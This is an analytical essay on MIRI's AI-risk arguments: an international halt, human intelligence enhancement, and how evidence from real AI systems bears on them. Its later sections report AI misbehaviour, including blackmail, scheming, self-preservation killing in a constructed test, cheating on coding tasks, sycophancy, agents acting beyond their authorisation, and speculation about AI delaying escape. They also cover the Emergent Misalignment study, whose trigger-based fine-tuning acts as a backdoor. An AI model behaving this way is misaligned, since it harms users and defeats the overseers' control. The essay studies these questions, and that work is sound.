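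MIRI acknowledged in 2024 that regulators might struggle to tell when it was safe to continue. It repeated Soares's suggestion that researchers work on enhancing people or emulating human brains instead of building AGI from scratch, because officials could more easily recognise success. The 2025 draft does not make this a condition for lifting the halt. When others complained that the agreement lacked an exit plan, one reader replied that it at least creates a body that can change the rules. That body's decisions would have to be unanimous, so a single government could keep the halt going indefinitely. This would be inconvenient if alignment had been solved, but much safer than letting either government end the halt alone.

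Some opponents worry more about the power the halt would give governments, which would monitor researchers and know where nearly every AI chip was. Scher and colleagues reply that the present race could leave between one and ten people in control of an aligned superintelligence, which they say would be far worse. This is an odd reply from MIRI, which expects that nobody could control a superintelligence.

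### The slowdown proposals of 2026

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei calls for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the speed of development, and eventually global cooperation. His proposal would slow development without banning training above a fixed limit. Another 2026 proposal, Plan A, is closer to MIRI's. According to *Agreements Have a Clock*, the United States and China would agree under Plan A to avoid a race in 2029, pause AI development in 2035 when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and resume it in 2040.

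MIRI wants to stop much earlier, before any AI can automate AI research. Scher and colleagues argue that nobody can predict when a model will become dangerous, and that once somebody has trained such a model, governments would have to control everyone who runs it. Governments would also have more chips to find if they waited. Scher and colleagues concede that a five-year pause might reduce the danger substantially compared with the current race, but they think alignment could easily take longer.

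Plan A would put AI at the level of top experts to work during the pause, which appeals to anyone who thinks AI can safely help with alignment. The choice between the plans depends largely on the earlier dispute about automated alignment research. MIRI would stop just before the most useful assistants arrived if Leike is right, but if Yudkowsky is, the dangerous systems would already exist when Plan A's pause began.

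### The grade, and whether the critics lowered the bar

By the grades taken from Soares's comparison, the halt is a "useful aid". It would not align any AI, and it would bring its full benefit only if somebody eventually solved the central difficulty, though it would keep people alive in the meantime. Its supporters at MIRI rate it more highly than that grade suggests because they think it is necessary.

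The critics claim only that a halt is more likely to succeed than any other plan, not that it will probably succeed. Suppose a halt has a 5 per cent chance of happening and lasting for decades, and that the extra time would give people an even chance of solving alignment. The plan would then have a 2.5 per cent chance of success, which is terrible but still better than a technical plan with a 1 per cent chance.

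Yudkowsky's limit of a 50 per cent risk does not rule this out, because it applies to switching on a dangerous AI. His support for funding Christiano showed that he does not need good odds to recommend trying something. The critics also have a reasonable argument for judging a halt differently from an alignment plan: if negotiations collapse, the world is probably still in the race it is in now and can try again, but if a company trusts an AI that it has failed to align, there may be nobody left to do so.

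Scher and colleagues add an argument that doesn't depend on Yudkowsky's degree of pessimism. They say even a 10 per cent chance of extinction is far more risk than governments accept from nuclear power or any other industry. Someone who thinks alignment will probably go well could support a halt on those grounds.

The critics are, however, more generous to the halt than to automated alignment research in one respect. They judge the halt technically sufficient if governments have the will to adopt it, while admitting that governments do not. They allow that automated alignment research might work if companies had a detailed plan and were much more cautious, but they call it an irresponsible gamble. Both plans depend on people behaving better than they do now. MIRI has some evidence that governments might, including an October 2026 memo that collects Chinese statements about global AI governance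 going back to 2017, but being willing to discuss governance is far from accepting a ban and foreign inspectors.

A failed attempt would also carry risks. Scher and colleagues foresee that leaders might suspect a secret project and have to choose between trusting the agreement and abandoning it to build a superintelligence themselves. Governments that had come to fear superintelligence but still distrusted each other might then race to build it first, as Yudkowsky worried in 2021.

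## Human intelligence enhancement as a route to alignment

A halt only postpones the danger, and Yudkowsky would prefer to use the extra time to make people more intelligent. Soares was less enthusiastic about the idea in his 2022 survey. He wrote, "I doubt we have the time, but sure, go for superbabies," and called it as dignified as any other attempt to get around the hard problem.

Yudkowsky went further in a podcast interview the day after his 2023 TIME article appeared. He said that a sane planet would shut down AI development and work on human intelligence enhancement, which, unlike building an extremely smart AI, had a chance of going right. If he could write the laws, he would exempt AI built purely for biology and not trained on internet text. But he called enhancement one "Hail Mary pass" among several, and doubted that genetically engineered people would arrive in time. He later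 summed up his message to humanity as "back off and augment". A later interview on The Trajectory was titled *Human Augmentation as a Safer AGI Pathway*.

Yudkowsky and Soares give the fullest endorsement in "Why would making humans smarter help?", part of the online supplement to their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They call enhancement the most promising of several things people could try after a halt to AI development. They consider it "very uncertain" that the plan would work, but think it deserves far more money and research than it gets. They also say that anyone who dislikes the idea can still join them in stopping AI. Neither man is known to have added to this in 2026.

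Most of the detailed work comes from Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a former MIRI researcher who regrets the years he spent on alignment itself. In *HIA and X-risk part 1* (tsvibt, 2025), he reports that Yudkowsky sees enhancement as a main way out, perhaps the main one. He adds that he supports it partly because Yudkowsky does, so their endorsements are not independent.

### Why smarter people might succeed

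Yudkowsky and Soares think people are not yet intelligent enough to tell a real solution to alignment from one that merely looks right. They compare today's researchers to alchemists, who could not tell that their apparent insights would never turn lead into gold. Researchers eventually correct most such mistakes through experiments, but no one could correct a fatal one afterward.

Yudkowsky and Soares give Einstein as an example of someone who needed less correction. He worked out general relativity from little evidence, long before satellite clocks confirmed it. They hope that people a step or two beyond him would notice when they were rationalising and stop expecting clever ideas to work when they don't. Such people would still make mistakes, but would not be systematically overconfident.

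Einstein is an awkward example, though, because he spent about thirty years on a unified theory of physics that never worked. Despite his foresight about one problem, he did not see that he was failing at another. A commenter on *Then maybe we should enhance human intelligence*, a discussion of Yudkowsky's interview, suggested that if the trouble is overconfidence, researchers could correct for it more easily by changing their habits and organisations. That might help, but it would not supply ideas that are beyond present researchers.

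The other half of the argument is that people come "pre-aligned", as the supplement puts it, whereas developers have to create good motives in an AI. Enhancement therefore only has to avoid damaging the motives people already have. (Yudkowsky relied on a similar premise when he accepted that an exact imitation of a good person would be as aligned as that person.) The enhanced researchers would also only need to become capable enough to design a superintelligence deliberately, instead of growing it by training. They would not have to stay sane while turning into superintelligences themselves.

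None of this explains how to align an AI, and a successful enhancement program could still leave no alignment proposal to review. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore approve of producing people better equipped to look for a method, without approving any method itself. Soares's 2022 remark treats enhancement as a way around the central difficulty, which makes it "off target" in the grades taken from his comparison. In the supplement, the enhanced researchers go on to solve that difficulty, so "useful aid" fits better.

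### Choosing among embryos

The mildest method, embryo selection, is already sold commercially. A couple having IVF can have their embryos' DNA tested and choose the one with the highest score on a polygenic predictor, which adds up the small effects of many genetic variants. Mother Jones' *Unnatural Selection* (2026) describes startups that offer this screening mostly to prevent disease but also to select for traits such as intelligence, and reports that its scientific validity is still disputed.

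Suppose a couple has ten embryos and a predictor that explains 10 per cent of the variance in IQ:

1. IQ has a standard deviation of 15 points. The part that the predictor captures has a standard deviation of √0.10 × 15, or about 4.7 points, across the population.
2. Siblings differ genetically less than strangers do. The variance among one couple's embryos is about half as large, which reduces the standard deviation to 4.7/√2, or about 3.4 points.
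3. The best of ten random draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The expected gain is 1.54 × 3.4, or about 5 IQ points.

This assumes the predictor works as well between siblings as between strangers. It may not, because some of its apparent effect could come from family circumstances that siblings share, such as having educated parents. If half of it did, the gain would be about 2.6 points. The couple also needs ten healthy embryos, and the chosen one has to survive to birth.

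In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, Benson-Tilsen cites a predictor that explains more than 12 per cent of the variance. He estimates that each standard deviation of genetic selection yields at least a third of a standard deviation of IQ. By that rule, choosing the best of ten embryos gains about 5.4 points. The agreement suggests the arithmetic is right, but it is not an independent check because his estimate relies on the same assumption about families.

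A gain of five points will not produce anyone a step beyond Einstein. Choosing from more embryos would not help much, because on the same assumptions even the best of a million would gain only about 16 points.

### Stronger methods

Benson-Tilsen wants there to be many people who are seven standard deviations above average in intelligence. That is an IQ of 205, which would occur by chance about once in a trillion births. He expects to achieve this through germline engineering, which means changing or selecting the genome a child starts life with. Scientists might edit many variants in a stem cell, or assemble a genome from the best available chromosomes. They might also put cells through several rounds of the gene shuffling that normally occurs when eggs and sperm form, keeping the best cells each time.

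He estimates that this last method could add 50 IQ points, bringing an average child to 150, and would require very roughly $100,000 and a few months of laboratory work. If such children varied as much as other people do, about one in 8,000 would reach 205, so his plan needs a great many such children. He acknowledges that his figures are rough and labels the survey's summary a "table of made-up numbers".

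Nobody has made such a child. The main obstacle is that scientists do not fully understand how to give the cell the chemical marks it needs to switch genes on and off correctly as the embryo develops. In a comment on Yudkowsky's interview, someone whose company works on gene editing said that one promising technique was held up for lack of $4 million to test it in primates.

The same commenter argued that existing human genetic variation is enough for a predicted IQ of 1,700. He pointed out that breeders have made chickens 40 standard deviations heavier than their wild ancestors. Another reader asked why intelligence should behave like a chicken's weight and not like running speed, which soon reaches physical limits. The advocate agreed that a real IQ of 1,700 might be impossible, since heads have to fit through birth canals and brains need energy. Predictions far beyond anyone who has ever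 lived are extrapolations, and predicting a gain of 50 points for an average child is much less of an extrapolation than predicting 205.

Enhancing adults would avoid the wait for children to grow up. But a commenter in *What does LessWrong EA think of human intelligence* notes that editing an adult brain would mean altering billions of cells, whereas germline engineers could edit just one. Many of the relevant genes also have their effect before adulthood. Benson-Tilsen puts the optimistic limit for adult editing at two or three standard deviations, or 30 to 45 IQ points. Connecting parts of the brain with electrodes is further off. He thinks a large effect would take more than a million connections, while current implants have fewer than 10,000 and kill more neurons than they record.

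There is also much less evidence for adult methods. Billions of living people provide evidence about which genes go with higher intelligence, but a volunteer who tries a new brain treatment provides one data point after perhaps a year. As *FAQ why not develop weak human intelligence amplification* explains, the hard part is having a good reason to think that a treatment raises general intelligence at all.

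Brain emulation would copy a person's brain into software, which people could then speed up or improve. Yudkowsky mentioned it in 2023 as another long shot, quite dangerous but without the "utter lethality" of AI. Benson-Tilsen thinks it would work but is more dangerous than the other methods. Researchers know little about the processes in neurons that take longer than about five seconds, and these matter for thinking. If they filled the gaps by trial and error, they might change the person's values without noticing. Even a partial success could teach developers how to build AGI. A comment on his survey cites a prediction market that gave emulation a 48 per cent chance by 2039, but distant forecasts on such markets are weak evidence because, as the reply points out, people prefer to bet on questions that pay out soon.

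### Whether it could come in time

Benson-Tilsen concedes in *FAQ isn't AGI coming too soon for reprogenetics to help* that germline engineering is almost useless if AGI arrives within 15 years. He has guessed elsewhere that $200 million to $1 billion could make germline engineering technically possible in five to ten years. The children would then need about twenty years to grow up, so the first might start work in the early 2050s. That is about twenty years after the median forecast for AGI in MIRI's 2023 poll. One of his readers made a wild guess, which he admitted was one, that enhancement would take about fifty years, because doctors would want to see a lightly modified generation reach adulthood before they attempted larger changes.

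He replies that speeding up the work is valuable even if it will probably be too late. Suppose AGI has a 5 per cent chance of arriving each year, and enhancement would save the world once it was ready. If enhancement took 50 years, the chance of it being ready in time would be 0.95^50, or 7.7 per cent. If it took 40 years, the chance would be 12.9 per cent. Saving ten years therefore raises the chance of survival by about five percentage points. If AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving each year, the gain is about one percentage point.

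The plan depends heavily on a halt. By the same arithmetic, if a halt cut the yearly chance from 5 per cent to 1, the probability of lasting 40 years would rise from 13 per cent to 67. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge this dependence in the supplement. They want many enhanced researchers to have years or decades to work, and do not expect them to win a race against AI companies.

Benson-Tilsen also doubts that AGI is close. He argues that AI systems have mostly learned their skills from human examples and may still lack the ability to form new ideas. Anthropic's August 2026 study is only weak evidence against him, because its agents mostly refined known techniques.

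Public hostility could add to the delay. In a 2021 question session, *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, Yudkowsky said the public's reaction to human genetic modification had left no room for good uses and driven the science into other countries. Benson-Tilsen is more hopeful, because almost the same technology could protect children from disease, which gives parents, scientists and investors a reason to develop it even if they don't care about AI.

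### Whether smarter people would build dangerous AI sooner

In January 2026 Benson-Tilsen collected the arguments against human intelligence enhancement, which he supports, in *HIA and X-risk part 2*. He worries most about theoretical AI research, which depends on difficult ideas and needs little equipment. Enhancement would probably speed up this research a great deal, and regulators would struggle to find it. Politicians and voters already alive would get little or no enhancement, so the rules might fall behind.

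Alignment research might also gain less from extra intelligence than capability research would. Capability researchers can run many experiments at once and combine the results, while each new alignment idea has to account for every earlier reason for failure. He thinks alignment mainly needs more extremely brilliant people, but capability research can also use moderately clever ones.

That is a particular problem for embryo selection. If it raised every child's IQ by five points, the share of people above 145 would nearly triple, from about 0.13 per cent to 0.38, but almost nobody would reach 205. Embryo selection, the method closest to use, would therefore mostly add people who, by this argument, help capability research more.

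His earlier essay replies that people who only want to make AI more powerful can try again after most failures, but those who want a safe superintelligence must get it right the first time, so foresight should help safety more. Smarter developers might also realise that they were building something that would kill them. He then applies a "reversal test". Few people think that making humanity less intelligent would reduce the danger, and it would be a strange coincidence if the present level were exactly the best. He admits that this is not proof, and the later essay answers that laws and customs have adapted to people as they are now, so a rapid change could weaken them even if the present level of intelligence is not the best.

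The evidence on whether intelligence brings good judgment about AI is discouraging. A commenter on the later essay pointed out that millions of people have IQs above 145, yet almost none of them work on the danger from AI, even now that AI is well known. He concluded that strategic judgment has surprisingly little to do with intelligence. Benson-Tilsen said this question was probably his most important remaining uncertainty. It matters just as much to Yudkowsky and Soares, because they want enhancement to improve judgment and the available predictors were built to predict IQ.

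### Whether enhanced people would keep human motives

Soares's evolutionary analogy for the sharp left turn is about a species that became more intelligent, so a critic could ask why kindness should survive another large gain in intelligence. One commenter on Yudkowsky's "back off and augment" message similarly complained that anyone terrified of machines smarter than people should also be uncomfortable around humans with an IQ above 300.

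Defenders reply that enhanced humans and AIs have different starting points. People already care about one another, at least somewhat, and keep the same brain structure and emotions after a modest enhancement. An AI may produce kind answers for reasons unrelated to caring about anyone. According to the supplement, the smartest people alive also have much the same social motives as everyone else. Nobody has evidence of this kind for superintelligent AI, but it doesn't cover people smarter than anyone now alive. Biology also limits the damage an enhanced person could do, since a person cannot make a million copies of himself overnight, though an emulation might.

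In the 2023 interview, Yudkowsky accepted that altering people can have unexpected effects, saying that breeding people for one trait would change others too. He thought that trying to make people nicer than anyone has ever been would take them outside the range that human psychology evolved to handle, and "weird stuff" would happen to them. A commenter on *New cause area human intelligence amplification* wanted to offer free cognitive enhancement only to people who also accepted moral enhancement, and Yudkowsky's concern is a difficulty for that proposal.

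The supplement proposes different safeguards: choosing people who are already visibly altruistic, enhancing them slowly, and having them work in an institution with good incentives. Yudkowsky and Soares take the risk of a power grab seriously but think it manageable. These safeguards suit adults, whose characters other people already know. Nobody can tell whether an embryo is altruistic, and the germline methods that look most likely to work apply only to embryos. An institution could still choose among the enhanced children once they had grown up, but those it didn't choose would have the same abilities and could work for anyone.

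Ordinary people would have trouble checking the enhanced researchers' solution, just as they would an AI's, and that difficulty is one of the critics' main objections to letting AI do the research. Yudkowsky and Soares would rather trust a human whose motives they roughly understand. People could partly test whether enhanced researchers know when they have succeeded by giving them hard problems with known answers and recording how confident they were in each solution. If they were right about 99 of every 100 answers that they called 99 per cent certain, that would support the claim. It would be weaker evidence about alignment, where nobody yet has a known answer to compare with theirs.

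## Whether results from real AI systems have changed the critics' minds

Outsiders could judge enhanced researchers by comparing their confidence with their results, and can judge the critics similarly. If evidence could satisfy a critic, it should sometimes make that critic more hopeful.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, say that whenever new evidence appears, Yudkowsky and Soares explain that their theory allowed for it all along. The three run the AI company Mechanize and say their critics tell them their work will destroy the world, so they are hardly neutral. They think a theory about what today's training methods produce should imply something testable about today's AI, and they call it "functionally unfalsifiable" if it doesn't. They admit it would be unreasonable to demand an example of a hostile superintelligence.

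Barnett and colleagues' main evidence is that millions of people use AI every day, often in situations unlike its training, and rarely catch it plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares had already answered that a language model's output is noisy evidence of its motives. The models learned to imitate human writing, and developers then repeatedly trained them to sound friendly, so they would sound friendly whatever their motives. Barnett and colleagues reply that a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office might also be planning to poison everyone, but nobody believes this without specific evidence.

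We trust the colleague partly because people have shared food for thousands of years and hardly ever poisoned it, and because his brain is much like everyone else's in the office. We have no such record for superintelligent AI. But Barnett et al. are right that a list of bad motives an AI might have is not evidence that it has any of them.

Barnett had complained before, in response to MIRI's communications strategy, that MIRI's researchers rarely make new predictions about what will happen before the catastrophe they expect. He put the chance of human extinction from AI this century below 20 per cent, and believed several people at MIRI put it above 80 per cent unless the world paused AI development. He thought anyone with a model good enough to justify such confidence should be able to use it to predict earlier events too.

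### Predicting the end but not the middle

Yudkowsky answers that an endpoint can be easier to predict than the path to it. His defenders give the example of a radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute. Nobody can say when it will decay, but the chance that it lasts an hour is 1 in 2^60, about one in a billion billion. Similarly, an ordinary player can't predict the moves of Stockfish, a very strong chess program, but can be sure of losing to it.

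These examples prove only that some endpoints are predictable. Physicists know the atom's half-life because they have watched many atoms decay, and we expect Stockfish to win because it has beaten many people. Barnett says he has seen no comparable reason to expect one particular outcome from AGI, and he questions whether people and AI would be playing a game that only one side can win. Another commenter pointed out that people who can foresee an ending can usually foresee part of the middle too. For example, an astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can say where it will appear next month, even if she doesn't know its colour.

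A stronger defence is that Barnett's own view may be no easier to test than his opponents'. If "a superintelligence would kill us" and "a superintelligence would spare us" imply the same things about chatbots, then chatbots can't test either claim, and it is unfair to call only the first unfalsifiable. One commenter was annoyed that people who used to deny that AGI was coming had dropped that half of their disagreement with MIRI, then declared the other half untestable. In a discussion of the essay by Barnett and colleagues, a reader added that some arguments about AI have to be logical. On this view, if a person can work out how an AI could deceive its trainers, that is a reason to worry about later models even if current ones can't do it.

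This defence protects the theory from the charge that it is unscientific, but it doesn't justify near-certainty. If nobody can test the claim yet, confidence above 80 per cent has to come entirely from the arguments, and experts who have read them disagree.

Another complaint is that MIRI did make predictions, and they were wrong. In a discussion of *reevaluating agi ruin in 2026*, a commenter who had spent a lot of time on MIRI's writing recalled that in about 2018 it seemed to imply an AI would improve itself within days or months, before anyone had seen anything remotely comparable. Deferring to that understanding would have led the commenter to make bad predictions. People now reply that this was only a scenario MIRI had not ruled out. If it was a forecast, MIRI's views were testable and part of them has failed; otherwise, Barnett's complaint about the lack of forecasts is stronger.

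### Whether knowing human values was the hard part

GPT-4 follows instructions sensibly and gives reasonable answers to moral questions. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Barnett (2023) argued that MIRI should therefore consider alignment somewhat easier than it had previously thought. He said MIRI had expected two difficulties, specifying a goal that captures what people want and getting an AI to pursue it. GPT-4 can tell good outcomes from bad ones nearly as well as an ordinary person, and it reports its judgment when asked. Barnett thought this mostly removed the first difficulty. He did not claim that GPT-4 cares about people, or that MIRI had expected a superintelligence to be ignorant of what people value.

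He supported this with MIRI's older texts. In a 2016 paper, Soares wrote that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". In a 2017 talk, Soares used the scene in the film *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. He called the scene fairly realistic for fictional AI, and said the first problem was that the broom's goal left out other things Mickey cared about.

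Yudkowsky answered that MIRI had always been talking about getting human values into an AI's preferences, not its predictions. The complexity of those values mattered because there was more to get in. His colleague Rob Bensinger explained why an AI should acquire knowledge more easily than the right motivation. An AI with false beliefs about people will make mistakes that training will correct. But an AI that cares nothing for people can be as good at astronomy as one that does care, so training it to be capable doesn't correct its goals.

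MIRI's technical agenda, in the 2017 version that Barnett quotes, supports both sides. In it, MIRI warns that a system "smart enough to figure out the intended goals" is not enough, because developers must also build it to pursue them. MIRI wrote this years before GPT-4, and Yudkowsky told Sam Harris in 2018 that the strawberry task was at least 90 per cent of the problem. So MIRI did not invent the distinction between knowing the intended goals and caring about them to escape Barnett's evidence.

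But the same agenda also calls it implausible, if not impossible, to write out people's intentions in a form a machine can use, even for simple tasks. It proposes that an AI should learn them instead, and treats that as a separate research problem. Yudkowsky's "always" is therefore too strong. MIRI kept its main requirement but gave too little credit for progress on the other one. Language models have extracted even approximate human values in a convenient form without killing anyone. A later reviewer of Barnett's post remembered that in about 2007 people thought only a superintelligence could do this, and that it would kill them first.

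Bensinger said that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to handle language this well so early, and that this changed some of their models. In 2010 Yudkowsky had praised someone's remark that controlling Earth's destiny is "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English". If that had been true, an AI that understood English would have arrived just before one that could control Earth's destiny, leaving no time to use the earlier AI for alignment.

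MIRI could have accepted all this and still rejected GPT-4's judgment as a goal for a superintelligence. Suppose a model judges plans well but rates one terrible plan in a million as excellent. A person who shows it a hundred plans will almost certainly miss the error. An AI that searches a billion plans for the highest rating will find about a thousand such plans and tend to choose one. Wentworth made a similar objection during the dispute, saying that on MIRI's view an AI that worked hard enough to get people's verbal approval would kill us, whatever the questions were supposed to be about.

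Barnett thinks that demanding better moral judgment from an AI than from a human is unreasonable and inconsistent with Yudkowsky's early essays. But the demand was not new in 2023, since the security expert in MIRI's 2017 dialogue worries about this kind of search for rare failures.

### The insecure-code experiment

Early in 2025, Betley and colleagues reported a result in *Emergent Misalignment* that most of the field had not expected. They further trained language models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, on about 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and the assistant provides code with security holes, without mentioning them. When the researchers then asked about other things, the models often said that AI should enslave humans, gave malicious advice or tried to deceive the user.

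Changing the training examples showed what mattered:

| Training examples | Behaviour on unrelated questions |
|---|---|
| Insecure code, with no warning to the user | Often malicious |
| Secure code | Normal |
| Insecure code that the user requests for a computer security class | Normal |
| Insecure code only when a trigger appears in the request | Malicious only when the trigger appears |
| Lists of numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911 | Sometimes malicious |

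The code is the same whether or not the user wants it for a class, so learning to write bad code cannot be the whole cause. The models seem to have learned something about harming a user who trusts them. But the effect was inconsistent. Mowshowitz notes in *On Emergent Misalignment* that even when a question invited the model to imagine ruling the world, only about half of the answers were bad.

Before publishing, the team showed other researchers a list of possible results that included the real ones, and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers found the real ones highly surprising. Quanta Magazine (2025) reports that researchers at Imperial College London also produced the effect, at higher rates, with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports.

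Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky as saying that he would not have predicted the result and that it was "*possibly* the best AI news of 2025 so far". He reasoned that if training a model to write bad code also makes it evil, the model must have one central distinction between good and bad, which covers code as well as politics and kindness. Developers could then change the rest of its behaviour by changing one part. He thought people might therefore be able to use more capable AI before it turned on them, perhaps for biotechnology or for enhancing human intelligence.

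He did not think it changed the eventual outcome. He compared current models to someone who has memorised a million routes through a town but has not yet formed a map. With a map, an AI's knowledge, planning and goals would be separate, so good behaviour in one area would no longer guarantee it in another. He also pointed out that, as far as he knew, the retrained models could still speak English, so their basic abilities could not be closely tied to their good behaviour. He warned against exaggerating small signs of hope, but said people should always adjust their views to all the evidence, even when it doesn't change their conclusion.

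Yudkowsky and Soares discuss this result in *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and call it "a positive update, albeit a minor one". They doubt that a model's idea of goodness is close enough to actual goodness for a superintelligence to pursue, and mention a model that refused to explain how to gut a fish because it considered this unethical. They also say that an AI can have a concept of goodness without being driven by it. For example, ChatGPT will say that nobody should encourage a psychotic person's delusions, and then encourage them.

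Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thought the same experiment was bad news. He already believed that good behaviour spreads easily from one task to another, because developers had found it fairly easy to make models both helpful and harmless. He learned only that bad behaviour can spread in ways nobody expects. He asked of people who were now reacting with hope, "why now?" The question also applies to Yudkowsky, who should have become a little more hopeful before 2025 if the earlier results pointed the same way.

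The experiment also gives some support to one of the critics' main claims, that developers don't get what they train for. Barnett and colleagues reject this claim because gradient descent adjusts every connection in a network, while evolution could only adjust genes. They compare training to raising a child in a culture that condemns lending money at interest, where the child will predictably condemn it too. But when Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code, it also produced text admiring Nazis. Barnett and colleagues could still answer that this is a very human kind of wickedness, not the alien kind that Yudkowsky and Soares expect. Sara Hooker, who leads the research institute Cohere Labs, drew a more optimistic lesson in Quanta Magazine, that "you can very effectively steer a model toward whatever objective you want".

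Yudkowsky's comparison with the map suggests that the link between insecure code and general malice should weaken as AI becomes more capable. In *Emergent Misalignment*, a talk about the experiment, Evans (2025), one of its leaders, said the effect was stronger in the newer GPT-4.1 and also appeared in models trained to reason at length. The link could still strengthen for a while and then weaken, as Mowshowitz expects, so this doesn't refute Yudkowsky. But neither man has said when the weakening should start, so no result so far could count against them.

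### Bad behaviour as evidence

The critics are quicker to use results that support them. In their supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares list six cases that they say look "just like" what their theory of alien drives predicts:

- Claude Opus 4 blackmailed people, schemed and wrote computer worms.
- Several models chose to kill a person to preserve themselves, in a hypothetical scenario that Anthropic constructed.
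- Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on coding tasks.
- Grok, the model from Elon Musk's company xAI, made antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler".
- ChatGPT became extremely sycophantic after an update.
- Some models drove users to delusion, psychosis and suicide.

Barnett and colleagues reply that people do all these things, so the list supports a theory of human drives at least as well. They also say the behaviour is rare. S.K., who wrote the line-by-line reply to their essay, answers that some of it is stranger than they acknowledge. One version of ChatGPT developed a persona obsessed with spirals. Grok became MechaHitler after its developers told it, more or less, not to avoid politically incorrect claims if it could support them. S.K. argues that hardly any human would react to that instruction that way, and adds that human drives would not be very reassuring either, since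 humans have committed genocide.

Whether the drives are human or alien matters less than it seems to, because a superintelligence with ordinary human selfishness could also be a disaster, as a reader of the essay pointed out. But if training gives AI roughly human motives, developers have at least some idea what they are dealing with.

The critics' treatment of AI-induced delusions shows the pattern that Barnett and colleagues object to, in which failures count as evidence for a theory but repairs do not count against it. Yudkowsky counts the delusions as evidence for his theory. He also says the companies have a decent chance of eventually getting them under control, but that their patches would only push the weirdness "further from view". S.K. cites an investigation from August 2025 in which Kimi K2, a Chinese model whose developers had not trained it to flatter people, induced psychosis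 least often. Barnett could take this as a sign that better training solves the problem, while Yudkowsky would consider it a patch.

This can't be entirely right, as some arithmetic shows. Suppose the pessimists' theory gives a 90 per cent chance that present AI systems behave well, and the optimists' theory gives 99 per cent. Someone who starts out thinking the theories equally likely should react as follows:

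| What the person observes | Probability of the pessimists' theory afterwards |
|---|---|
| Good behaviour | 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.99) = 48 per cent |
| Bad behaviour | 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.01) = 91 per cent |

The critics may therefore fairly become much more confident when an AI behaves badly, because bad behaviour was less likely. But if bad behaviour counts as evidence at all, good behaviour must count too, and it should make them slightly less confident. Yudkowsky and Soares come close to accepting this when they say that an AI's friendliness is "just not very much evidence" about its internal state, which leaves room for it to be some evidence.

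### The unauthorised actions of 2026

MIRI reasonably treats the incidents of 2026, in which AI agents took actions nobody had authorised, as a reason for urgency. The incidents are strong evidence that present methods do not reliably keep agents within their instructions.

Unauthorised actions by AI agents are weaker evidence for the claim that a superintelligence would kill everyone. An agent may exceed its instructions because it wants a high score on its task, because it misunderstood them, or because it has some lasting goal of its own. The critics' argument depends on AI systems having lasting goals that survive a large gain in capability, and an unauthorised action alone doesn't show whether an agent has any.

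The incidents even count slightly against S.K.'s suggestion that an AI might wait to escape until it could succeed. An AI that was waiting would also avoid getting caught in smaller offences. The agents of 2026 did get caught, so either they were not hiding a long-term plan or they hid it badly. If a critic explains good behaviour as patience and bad behaviour as a sign of the AI's true goals, no behaviour could count against the critic's view.

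Soares avoids this problem better than most. In 2022 he said that he expected little evidence about the sharp left turn before it happened, and that well-behaved language models would not reassure him. He gives present AI nearly the same chance of behaving well whether or not the turn is coming. He can therefore ignore years of good behavior from chatbots without changing his theory, and Barnett and colleagues can't accuse him of making up the excuse afterwards.

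If he expects the same behaviour whether he is right or wrong, the incidents of 2026 and the six cases in the supplement shouldn't make him more confident about the turn. They are evidence only against the view that alignment was already easy. He also can't expect anyone else to share his confidence because of how AI has behaved so far. He has named results that could change his mind, so his theory is not strictly unfalsifiable, but he hasn't described them precisely enough for anyone else to check.

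The agents that MIRI's 2026 memo warns about may make part of the theory easier to test. S.K. explains the absence of plots to take over the world by the fact that no existing AI could survive without humans. If agents become able to sustain themselves, as MIRI expects, that explanation will no longer work. If thousands of such agents then had real opportunities to escape, and investigators with good records found that none had tried, the critics could still say that surviving is much easier than defeating humanity and that a clever AI would wait. But if the critics wrote down now how many attempts they expect, and by when, everyone could check their predictions.
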